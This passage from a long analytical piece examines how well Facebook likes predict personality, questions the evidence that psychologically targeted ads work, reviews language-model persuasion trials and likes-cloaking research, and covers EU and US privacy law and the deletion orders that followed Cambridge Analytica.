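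If predicted scores vary as much as real ones, a model needs a correlation above 0.5 to beat guessing the average for everyone, and few personality models reach that. At a correlation of 0.3, the predictions must have less than 0.6 times the spread of the real scores to beat that guess. Ordinary least-squares regression shrinks its predictions towards the average, so Kogan's scores probably came from another method or from stretching the predictions to look like questionnaire scores. He told Hindman that GSR had developed its own technique and had not published it.

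Shrinking the scores makes no difference to a campaign that wants a list of the most neurotic voters. Multiplying every score by 0.3 doesn't change the order, so the list has the same names, and the top tenth are still about half a standard deviation more neurotic than average. Being less accurate than guessing the average for everyone is a serious fault in a score that describes one person, but it doesn't matter for ranking.

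Kogan had reasons to choose the less flattering comparison. He was writing in the middle of a scandal, eight days before he was due to testify, and Hindman noted that anyone in that position might play down their contribution. Nobody outside the project can check the figures. But a correlation of 0.3 is close to what other researchers have found with likes, and the ICO, which had no interest in excusing Kogan, also thought the predictions were weak. SCL had scores to sell, so it had an incentive to make them look more accurate.

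### Personality or demographics?

Hindman argues that the dimensions in a model like Kogan's reflect age, gender, race, education and politics more strongly than personality, and that the personality score is built from those dimensions. A group that Cambridge Analytica could describe as low in openness and high in neuroticism could, he argues, equally be described as less educated older Republican men.

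A model can predict personality to some extent from gender alone. Suppose women average 0.4 standard deviations higher than men on neuroticism. The scores from a model that used only each person's gender would then have a correlation of 0.4 / √(0.4² + 4), or about 0.20, with the real ones. That is two-thirds of Kogan's 0.3, and adding age and education would raise it further.

Hindman overstates how well such a model guesses demographics, because he reads AUCs as percentages of correct labels, but his argument holds without that error. His argument also means that the scores were less useful to SCL than they would be to most buyers. SCL already had consumer data and voter files with ages and addresses, so it learned nothing new from whatever part of a personality score really reflected age or gender.

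Campaigns can do harm without personality scores. *Digital voter suppression ads tied to lower election turnout* (Petrova, 2026) reports that undisclosed ads discouraging voting in the 2016 election were heavily aimed at particular demographic groups, and that people who saw them were less likely to vote than people who didn't see them. The ads may not have caused this difference, because the advertisers may have picked people who were already unlikely to vote.

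Kogan added that the project made little sense for Facebook advertising, because Facebook's own tools were a far better way to reach people by personality. This claim was convenient for him too, but a team that included Kosinski and Stillwell had by then shown how to use those tools this way.

### Three campaigns on Facebook

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments that targeted people without scoring each person's personality. Facebook let advertisers choose people by interest but not by personality, so the researchers used the myPersonality data to calculate the average personality of each page's fans. They then entered the pages with the most extraverted or most introverted fans as target interests. "Making People Laugh" was on the extravert list and "Stargate" on the introvert list.

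Targeting people by the pages they like separates extraverts from introverts weakly. Fans of the extravert pages averaged 0.54 standard deviations above the mean for extraversion, and fans of the introvert pages only 0.20 below it. If the fans' scores follow a bell curve, about 42% of the introvert pages' fans were more extraverted than average. These averages came from American users up to 2012, while the first campaign ran in Britain.

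For a beauty retailer, designers made five ads for introverts and five for extraverts, and 38 women confirmed that the two sets looked different in the intended way. The ads ran for seven days to British women aged 18 to 40. In both the introverted and extraverted audiences, one group saw the introvert ads and another saw the extravert ads. The campaign reached 3,129,993 people, who made 10,346 clicks and 390 purchases. People who saw an ad matching their audience's personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy as people who saw the other kind (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.90), but they were no more likely to click.

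The second campaign advertised a crossword app to people in the United States for twelve days, targeting them by openness. It reached 84,176 people and produced 500 installs. Matched ads got 1.38 times as many clicks and 1.31 times as many installs as mismatched ads.

The company advertising a bubble-shooter game already had an audience, women of 35 and over who liked similar games. The researchers found that fans of those games were more introverted than average. The researchers then compared the company's usual text, which promised "Intense action and brain-bending puzzles", with one that asked whether the reader had had a hard day and suggested a puzzle to wind down. Among 534,250 people, the second text got 1.30 times as many clicks and 1.15 times as many installs.

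The last campaign is the weakest evidence for matching. Only one audience saw the two texts, so the relaxed one might have worked better on any audience. Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting that this does not fully explain the result.

The headline figures in the abstract, up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases, are the best results for each measure and come from different campaigns. Stanford Graduate School of Business quoted Kosinski as saying the research confirmed that psychological targeting is "effective as a tool of digital mass persuasion".

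### Who saw which ad?

An experiment must assign treatments at random. On Facebook, the advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform's software then selects which people in it see the ad, favouring those it predicts will respond. Two ads aimed at the same audience can therefore reach different kinds of people. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson raised this objection to the three campaigns in a 2018 letter to the journal that had published the results.

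Differences in who sees each ad can distort a comparison between them, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in the introvert audience, 50 in 100,000 regular online shoppers buy the product, compared with 5 in 100,000 of everyone else, whether they see either ad or none. If the software shows one ad to a group containing 25% regular shoppers and the other to a group containing 10%, about 16 people per 100,000 buy in the first group and 9.5 in the second. The first ad appears about 1.7 times as effective, although neither had any effect.

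The published numbers show signs of uneven delivery. In the crossword campaign, the ad for low-openness people reached 18,210 members of the low-openness audience, while the other ad reached only 8,926 of them. Randomly assigning people to the two ads with equal odds would not produce a gap this large, though budgets may explain it.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain the effects, and the design gives them some support. If the software had found better customers for one of the ads, that ad would have sold more to both audiences. In the beauty campaign each kind of ad sold more to its own audience, so uneven delivery could explain the result only if it favoured different ads in the two groups. That is possible, because the software chooses viewers separately for each ad and audience, but it would require more of a coincidence. The effects also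 remained after controlling for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword one, though those controls can't remove differences in shopping habits.

They proposed that future studies use the platform's own A/B tests, which are meant to divide users at random between two ads. This is a poor remedy, because Braun and Schwartz (2024) later showed with simulations and a real A/B test that each ad can still end up with a different mix of viewers. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025) advises advertisers to keep using the tests if they only want to know which ad will do better on the same platform with the same settings, but warns against treating the result as the effect of the ad itself.

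The same distinction seems to apply to the 2017 campaigns. A beauty retailer that repeated the campaign on Facebook as it was then could reasonably have expected more sales from matched ads. But it is uncertain whether the women bought *because* the ad suited their personality.

### How large is the effect, and compared with what?

Byron Sharp, a marketing professor, questioned the size of the effects. According to SmartCompany's *No guarantee of higher click-through rates*, Sharp and other researchers pointed out that click rates in the beauty campaign were below Facebook's average of about 0.9%, and that mismatched ads sometimes got more clicks. Both points are correct. The overall rate was 0.33%, and extravert ads had a click rate of 0.36% among introverts and 0.32% among extraverts. But a low click rate in one campaign could reflect the product or the pictures, and the crossword campaign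 reached 1.34%. A stronger reason for doubt is that in the largest campaign, matching had no effect on clicks but a large effect on purchases, which are far rarer and so more affected by luck.

Of every 100,000 people shown a matched ad, 15.1 made a purchase, compared with 9.8 of every 100,000 shown a mismatched one. The correlation between seeing a matched ad and buying was about 0.002. An effect this small can still be profitable, since the whole beauty campaign cost only about £3,800. Among introverts, advertising cost £7.80 per purchase with the matching ad and £15.93 with the other.

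All these comparisons set a matching ad against a mismatched one, though. No sensible advertiser would choose a mismatched ad on purpose. The realistic alternative is to show everybody whichever single ad works best, and the published counts allow that comparison:

| Audience | Buyers or installs per 100,000, matching ad | Same, other ad |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer, introverts | 15.9 | 8.1 |
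| Beauty retailer, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

If both audiences in the beauty campaign had seen the same ads, the introvert ads would have been the better choice. They would have sold to about 13.6 people per 100,000, against 15.1 with matching, which reduces the advantage of matching from 54% to 11%. The remaining advantage comes entirely from the extraverts, where the difference between 117 and 90 purchases could easily be chance.

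In the crossword campaign, tailoring ads to personality had no advantage over showing everyone the low-openness ad. That ad did better than the high-openness ad with both audiences, although the difference was not significant among high-openness people.

This comparison is slightly unfair to matching because it picks the winning ad after the results are in, whereas an advertiser would have to run a small trial first to find it. But testing two ads costs little and requires no assumptions about anyone's personality.

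### Messages written by language models

Writing a separate message for every kind of reader used to need designers and copywriters. A language model can do it in seconds, which has revived the question of whether targeting by personality works. The newer trials avoid the delivery problem because the researchers control what each participant reads. But they usually measure what people say about a message straight after reading it, not what they later buy or how they vote.

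*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024) covers the closest successor to the Facebook campaigns. In the study, ChatGPT wrote ads for Nike trainers to suit each Big Five trait, exercise advice for people motivated by gains or by avoiding losses, and climate appeals based on different moral values. Personalised messages were more influential overall than non-personalised ones.

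Political ads give similar results for openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) used political ads that ran on Facebook in Britain between 2019 and 2021. A language model estimated how much each text would appeal to open people. In three studies with 666, 432 and 669 participants, people found ads matched to their openness more persuasive than other ads. A pop-up warning that the ad might be targeted made no meaningful difference.

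In slides from a 2025 talk at CWI, a Dutch research institute, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky showed how a model can produce both versions of an ad from one original. In his vaccine example, the version for open readers used the line "Experience the extraordinary", while the version for less open readers urged them to take the traditional approach and protect their families. Lewandowsky concluded that such tailoring makes ads more persuasive and that advertisers could do it at scale.

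These trials show that matching a message to a trait can matter when the trait comes from a questionnaire. A campaign working from likes would know the trait much less accurately. If the effect grows steadily with the trait, a correlation of 0.10 with measured traits would shrink to 0.03 with scores as accurate as Kogan's. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.10 takes about 800 people who each see one message, while detecting 0.03 takes about 8,700. A study with several hundred participants can therefore find a clear effect of matching without showing whether a campaign could use it on people who haven't taken a questionnaire.

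### Does tailoring beat one good message?

Trials that include a strong untailored message give a mixed answer, and most of them tailor to politics and demographics instead of personality.

The best result for targeting comes from an experiment that MIT News reported in 2023. The researchers tested a set of political ads, then trained a model on the results to predict which ad would work best for which kind of person. Ads chosen this way persuaded people more than the ad that had done best overall, and more than a randomly chosen one. Matching ads to several personal characteristics was no better than matching them to one. Unlike psychological targeting, this method relied on measured responses to the ads and needed no theory of what introverts, for example, want to hear.

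*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024) tested messages that GPT-4 tailored to what participants had disclosed about themselves. The messages covered renewable energy, NATO, sanctions on China and digital privacy. They changed opinions, but the tailored messages were not significantly more persuasive than the untailored ones. Messages using nine attributes did no better than messages using one, and no single attribute gave an advantage over the others.

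Tailoring a message to personality may add little partly because a competent general argument already achieves most of the persuasive effect, and language models are good at writing such arguments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness between messages from models and messages from people. A tailored message has to improve on the general argument, and it can be less persuasive if it replaces a strong argument with one that merely sounds like the reader.

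The meta-analysis by Perla and colleagues is the broadest evidence on the full chain from digital traces to a score to a tailored message. They found that personality-tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. Once they allowed for flaws in design and testing, the combined effect of predicting a personality and writing for it approached zero. An average near zero does not rule out a profitable campaign, since even the beauty retailer's result amounts to a correlation of 0.002, but it counts against the idea that a campaign could use personality scores to sway large numbers of voters.

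The 2017 campaigns remain the best evidence that matching ads to personality changes what people buy, but they don't show that matched ads work better than one good ad. A convincing test would predict people's personalities from their likes, randomly assign them to a tailored message or the best general one, and count purchases or votes for everyone assigned, including those who never noticed the message. With effects as small as the ones above, the test would need to reach millions of people.

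## Limiting what can be inferred from likes

Users can hide their likes, platforms can refuse to share them, and legislators can restrict predictions or require companies to delete the models that make them. Each measure prevents only some predictions.

### Finding the likes that matter

To block a prediction, a user has to know which likes produce it, and these often seem unrelated to the trait. In *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, Daizhuo Chen, Fraiberger, Moakler and Provost looked them up in the model itself. They imagined a company that advertises to the 10% of users with the highest scores for a trait, and then counted the likes that each of those users would have to hide to leave that group. They call this cloaking, and it works like this:

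1. Take the weight that the regression gives to every page.
2. Add up the weights of the pages the user has liked, which gives the user's score.
3. Hide the like with the largest weight and recalculate the score.
4. Repeat until the score drops below the cut-off for the top 10%.

Suppose a user has a score of 2.0, the cut-off is 1.6, and the three largest weights among the user's likes are 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08. Hiding the first two likes lowers the score to 1.63, and hiding the third lowers it to 1.55. Because the model adds up the weights of a user's likes, hiding fewer than three could not bring this score below the cut-off.

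Across 23 traits, the average was 7.5 likes, or 2–3% of a typical user's list. The table gives averages for some of these traits under three kinds of model.

| Company is looking for people who are | Regression on 100 dimensions | Regression on all likes | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesbian | 3.1 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| Very extraverted | 4.4 | 3.6 | 58.0 |
| Very conscientious | 4.7 | 3.4 | 24.5 |
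| Very agreeable | 5.0 | 2.9 | 8.7 |
| Gay (men) | 5.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| Very open | 6.7 | 3.7 | 37.4 |
| Very neurotic | 9.1 | 2.3 | 125.2 |
| Female | 10.0 | 11.6 | 320.7 |
| Aged 37 or over | 10.3 | 7.3 | 37.7 |
| Single | 13.7 | 10.2 | 101.7 |
| Average of all 23 traits | 7.5 | 5.5 | 50.6 |

Users have to hide about twice as many likes to keep the first model from inferring their gender or age as they do for most personality traits. Evidence of gender is spread over so many likes that hiding a few leaves plenty behind. A high extraversion score is usually based on less evidence.

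Results for individual users vary widely around the averages. Of two users with a high predicted probability of being gay, one's probability fell sharply after fewer than ten likes were removed, while the other's hardly changed.

People who have a trait generally have to hide more likes to keep the model from inferring it than people the model flags by mistake. Men correctly flagged as gay had to hide 10.9 likes on average, compared with 3.2 for men flagged wrongly. For people flagged as Muslim, the averages were 27.8 and 2.9.

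### What a hidden user has achieved

Leaving the top 10% is a modest goal, because a user who has just dropped below the cut-off still scores higher than almost 90% of people.

Dropping out of the top 10% can have little effect on the gender a model infers. The 2013 model had an AUC of 0.93 on a sample that was 62% female. Assuming bell curves as before, a user exactly at the cut-off for the top 10% has a probability of about 99% of being a woman. A woman who hides ten likes would disappear from one advertiser's list, but the model would still classify her as female. To bring her probability down to 50%, she would have to lower her score about five times as far, which would mean hiding more than 50 likes because the first ten were her most telling.

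Hiding likes also needs the company's cooperation. Only the company has the weights, so it would have to build the tool and leave the hidden likes out of its own predictions. Facebook's audience settings only stop other people from seeing a like, which stays on Facebook's servers. In 2014 Facebook introduced "Why am I seeing this ad?", which Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues describe as giving users only partial transparency. They suggest a company might gain by offering full control, because customers would be more satisfied and few would use it.

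### New likes undo the protection

People keep liking pages after hiding some of their likes. In *The Impact of Cloaking Digital Footprints on User Privacy and Personalization* (2023), Goethals, Matz and colleagues simulated this with 220,489 myPersonality users. They removed a random half of each person's likes, fitted the models to the rest and cloaked everyone in the top 5%. Then they gradually put the removed likes back, as if the users had just clicked them.

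Among people the model flagged as male, 57.6% were still hidden after their likes had grown by 10%, and 21.5% after their likes had doubled. More than 80% of the people flagged as Republicans became targets again.

The researchers follow one user, whom they call John. With 88 likes, he has a score of 0.161 for being a Republican, above the 0.148 cut-off for targeting. Hiding "Conservative" and "Chick-fil-A" lowers his score to 0.140. When his list grows to 175 likes, his score is 0.225 even with those two pages hidden. The cut-off has risen to 0.194 as other users' likes have also grown, but John is a target again because he now also likes "Sarah Palin" and "The Tea Party Patriots".

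A better method is to hide whole topics. Goethals and colleagues sorted the pages into 50 groups with a technique similar to SVD. When John hides "Conservative", the tool also hides every other page in its group, including pages he likes later. After his list of likes has doubled, his score is 0.126, well below the cut-off. Of the people flagged as male, 86.6% were still hidden after their likes had doubled. Using Facebook's own page categories worked less well and hid more pages, probably because a category such as "Public Figure" mixes politicians with other public figures.

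Hiding topics leaves fewer likes for recommendations the user may want. John keeps 149 of his 175 likes, compared with 173 under the first method. The researchers also tested how well the remaining likes predicted the Big Five personality traits. Accuracy fell only slightly in most cases and fell most when users hid their gender, but even then their personality was hardly protected.

The simulation assumes that people's tastes stay the same, because the data had no dates. Someone whose interests change might stay hidden for longer.

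### The company can change its model

Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues kept their models fixed while users hid likes, but a real company refits its models. If many gay men hid "Wicked The Musical", the page would lose its predictive value and the regression would put more weight on other pages those men like. Each user would then need a new list of likes to hide.

A company could also make hiding harder by choosing a different model. The last column of the table above is for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats each like as separate evidence. Suppose ten country singers have the same fans. A regression divides the weight of the shared pattern among the ten pages, while naive Bayes counts it in full for each page, so a fan of all ten gets an extreme score and has to hide many pages to reduce it.

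With the naive Bayes model, the average number of likes to hide rose from 7.5 to 50.6. For women it was 320.7, more than the 209 likes of the average user in that sample, so the women ranked highest by the model must have unusually long lists. The model predicted slightly less accurately than the regressions, a small loss for a company that wants to make hiding likes ineffective.

A person who hides every like can still be easy to profile from other data. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes a system that uses a language model to draw conclusions from the data on a person's phone. The conclusions were sometimes wrong, but they were often more accurate and more specific than the advertising industry's. Some were about people close to the phone's owner.

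### Closing access to outsiders

Facebook's most effective change was to stop apps from collecting data about their users' friends. According to the ICO, about 300,000 people worldwide used Kogan's app, and Facebook estimated that it had collected data on up to 87 million, or about 290 other people for each user. Without access to friends' data, GSR would have needed the agreement of everyone it wanted to score. Paying 30 million Americans the three or four dollars it paid each survey taker would have cost at least $90 million, over a hundred times what it spent.

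Existing apps had a year before the change applied to them. On May 6, 2014, Kogan applied for access beyond that year. Facebook turned him down because the request broke its terms, but left the app running. GSR signed its contract with SCL about a month later and collected the data during the grace period. The new rules also had no effect on copies that had already left the platform.

In 2022 Facebook also removed advertisers' options to select people by health, race, religion, politics or sexual orientation, though they could still select by gender. Goethals and colleagues cite reporting by The Markup, a non-profit news organisation, that "Hispanic Culture" had been removed but "Spanish Language" was still available. They expect such removals to fail, because there are millions of pages and few people like the ones that state a trait openly.

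None of these restrictions applies to Facebook's own models. Facebook has all its users' likes and can train on millions of profiles that list an age and a gender. It would need questionnaire answers only to fit a personality model like the 2013 one.

### What Meta uses in 2026

On December 16, 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with its AI features, as well as signals such as likes, to choose the posts and ads they see. According to Meta (2025), someone who chats about hiking may see ads for hiking boots, just as if they had liked a hiking page. The announcement applied to most regions.

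Facebook's revised privacy policy covers users' prompts to its AI and the AI's responses. Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* notes that the policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. In October 2026, TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* reported, based on internal instructions, that Meta's personal assistant Muse maps its users' contacts, including people who don't use Muse.

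Meta also receives records of purchases and other activity from outside businesses. It had long used them for ads, and in June 2026 it announced that they would also shape people's feeds and AI responses from July in the United States and some other countries. At the same time, it removed a setting that let users disconnect this activity from their accounts (Meta, *Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses*, 2026). The remaining setting controls whether Meta uses the data to personalise what users see, but switching it off does not stop Meta from collecting the data, as Gangwar (2026) points out in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites*.

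Meta says it does not base ads on conversations about people's health, politics, ethnicity, sexual orientation, union membership, or religious and other beliefs. This list leaves out age, gender and personality. It also applies to a conversation's topic, so it may not cover a chat about musicals, even if a model could treat an interest in musicals as weak evidence of sexual orientation.

Courts and regulators can impose limits on the platform. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle a case brought by nearly every US state and territory. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections*, reports that Meta must offer users under 18 a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. The settlement does not give adults this right.

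### Is a prediction personal data?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this includes values a system computes, whether or not the person supplied the data behind them. An openness score attached to a Facebook account is therefore personal data.

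This lets people ask a company for the scores it holds on them and object to profiling for direct marketing, which the company must then stop. In 2024, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the European Court of Justice ruled that Meta could not use all the personal data it held for advertising without limits on time or type of data.

The right to correct inaccurate data is less useful. In *Nowak*, an earlier case about exam papers, the court distinguished errors in the record of an assessment from the assessment itself, and the right to correction covers only the errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that the law sets no method for showing that an inference is inaccurate. If a model gives a man a 67% probability of being male, he can't call that false. Someone who disputes an openness score could take a questionnaire, but scores on the short one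 from 2013 correlate at only 0.50 when people take it twice.

### Sensitive data, and the traits outside it

The GDPR prohibits companies from processing special categories of data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory feature, lists these categories as racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data, health, sex life and sexual orientation. The list does not include age, gender or personality.

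The European Court of Justice has interpreted the list broadly. Case C-184/20 concerned a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online, including their partners' names. The court ruled in 2022 that a partner's name is sensitive data if readers can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it.

Case C-252/21, decided in 2023, was about Meta's collection of data on people's visits to other websites and apps. The court held that such data is sensitive if it reveals something on the list, even if the information is wrong and even if the company was not looking for it. A company that flagged men as gay from their likes could not defend itself by pointing out that 85% of its flags were wrong. The court also held that people who click "like" or "share" buttons on such sites make the information public themselves, and so lose the protection, only if they had deliberately chosen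 settings that let anyone see it.

It is uncertain how far the two rulings reach, because neither sets a minimum strength for the link between a piece of data and a sensitive trait. A partner's name makes a person's sexual orientation almost certain, but liking "Wicked The Musical" is only weak evidence of it. If such weak evidence counted, nearly all likes would be sensitive data.

Even the broadest reading does not cover the traits studied most often, because knowing someone's age or extraversion does not reveal anything on the list. Neuroticism is the one arguable case. A campaigner could argue that a high score is evidence about mental health, and a company could reply that it describes an ordinary temperament.

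| Attribute | Accuracy from likes, 2013 | Sensitive under the GDPR | Sensitive in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | AUC 0.93 | No | No |
| Age | r = 0.75 | No | No |
| Big Five traits | r = 0.29 to 0.43 | No | No |
| Ethnic origin | AUC 0.95 | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual orientation (men) | AUC 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Political views | AUC 0.85 | Yes | No |
| Religion | AUC 0.82 | Yes | Yes |

Two newer European laws use the same list of special categories. The Digital Services Act bars online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special-category data. Extraversion is not on the list, so this ban does not cover a campaign like the beauty retailer's in 2017, which targeted women by that trait. The act also bars platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling by any trait, when the platform is reasonably certain that they are minors. Age predicted from likes would be a poor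 basis for that certainty, since the 2013 model would estimate a 16-year-old's age at about 20 on average.

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, is stricter. Online campaigns may target people only with data collected from them directly, and only with their explicit consent specifically for political advertising. Kogan's scores for his users' friends would fail both conditions. But the ban on profiling again refers to the special categories, so a campaign could still try to use a consenting voter's predicted personality. Meta avoided the question by ending political ads in the EU.

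### Changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under one change, information would not have counted as personal data for a company that could not reasonably identify the person. The GDPR might then not have applied to a firm holding likes under random ID numbers.

The member states rejected that part. They agreed their position on October 21, 2026. It keeps the existing definition and adds standards for data with the names replaced, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. It is not yet law, because the member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament. Parliament had paused its own talks after a dispute within its largest group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv.

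### American state laws

California's privacy law defines personal information to include inferences that a business draws to build a profile of someone's characteristics, such as their "psychological trends". A Big Five score fits that description well. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people who ask a business for their data are entitled to see these inferences, even if the business generated them internally.

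The right to deletion is narrower because it applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer. A business could delete someone's likes on request and argue that it may keep the score inferred from them.

California also lets consumers limit the use of sensitive information. Like the European list, California's list of such information includes ethnic origin, religion and sexual orientation but not gender or personality. Virginia's law requires consent for sensitive data, which includes data collected from a known child. For adults, the main protection in Virginia is a right to opt out of targeted advertising and some kinds of profiling.

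*Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticises the assumption that AI can infer anything from anything, and the results for likes support some scepticism, since personality is hard to predict from them. But likes predict age and gender well, so the law's weaker protection of these traits is not due to difficulty in predicting them. Legislators chose which kinds of data to protect more strongly according to the harm that disclosure could do. That is reasonable for gender, which is seldom secret, but less so for a predicted personality, which few people know about and which an employer or lender could use against the person.

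### Deleting the model as well as the data

A company can delete the data it used to train a model and still keep the model. The 2013 model needs one weight per page for each trait, so for the Big Five and 55,814 pages it needs about 279,000 numbers, which fit in a file of about two megabytes. A company could erase the records of all 58,466 volunteers, keep this file and go on scoring anyone whose likes it obtained.

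For this reason the FTC's settlement with Kogan and Nix went beyond the raw data. According to the Benton Institute's *FTC Grants Final Approval to Settlement with Former Cambridge Analytica CEO*, the two men had to destroy the personal information collected through the app and any related work product that originated from it. In a case like this, work product can include

- the dimensions and the regression weights
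- the personality scores of tens of millions of people
- any later model that used those scores.

The last item covers the partisanship models that SCL had trained with GSR's data and applied to everyone in its database.

An individual's request for deletion does much less. Removing one person's data barely changes a model, and under European law the request applies to the model only if the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says this depends on whether someone could extract information about a person from the model. That is almost certainly impossible for a regression on popular pages. But the weight for a page with a single liker reflects that person's trait, which is another reason to drop such pages before fitting.

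The ICO's inquiry into SCL illustrates how difficult enforcement is. Employees searched the company's servers for GSR's data in early 2016 and ran scripts to delete more of it in April 2017. Around then Nix signed a certificate telling Facebook that the data was permanently gone. The passage the ICO quotes from the certificate mentions Facebook data but no models. The ICO found signs that staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked. It also found data in personal Gmail accounts and evidence that GSR's material had reached Eunoia and two universities. It made the people it contacted certify that they had deleted their copies, and it arranged for models as well as data in the seized material to be destroyed.

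SCL had also discussed running its own version of the survey, which would have given it new training data that an order about GSR's app might not have covered.

Models based on likes lose accuracy as pages lose popularity, but enforcement is also slow. The FTC filed its complaint in 2019, more than four years after SCL received its first scores and almost three years after the election in which the ICO suspects it used them.
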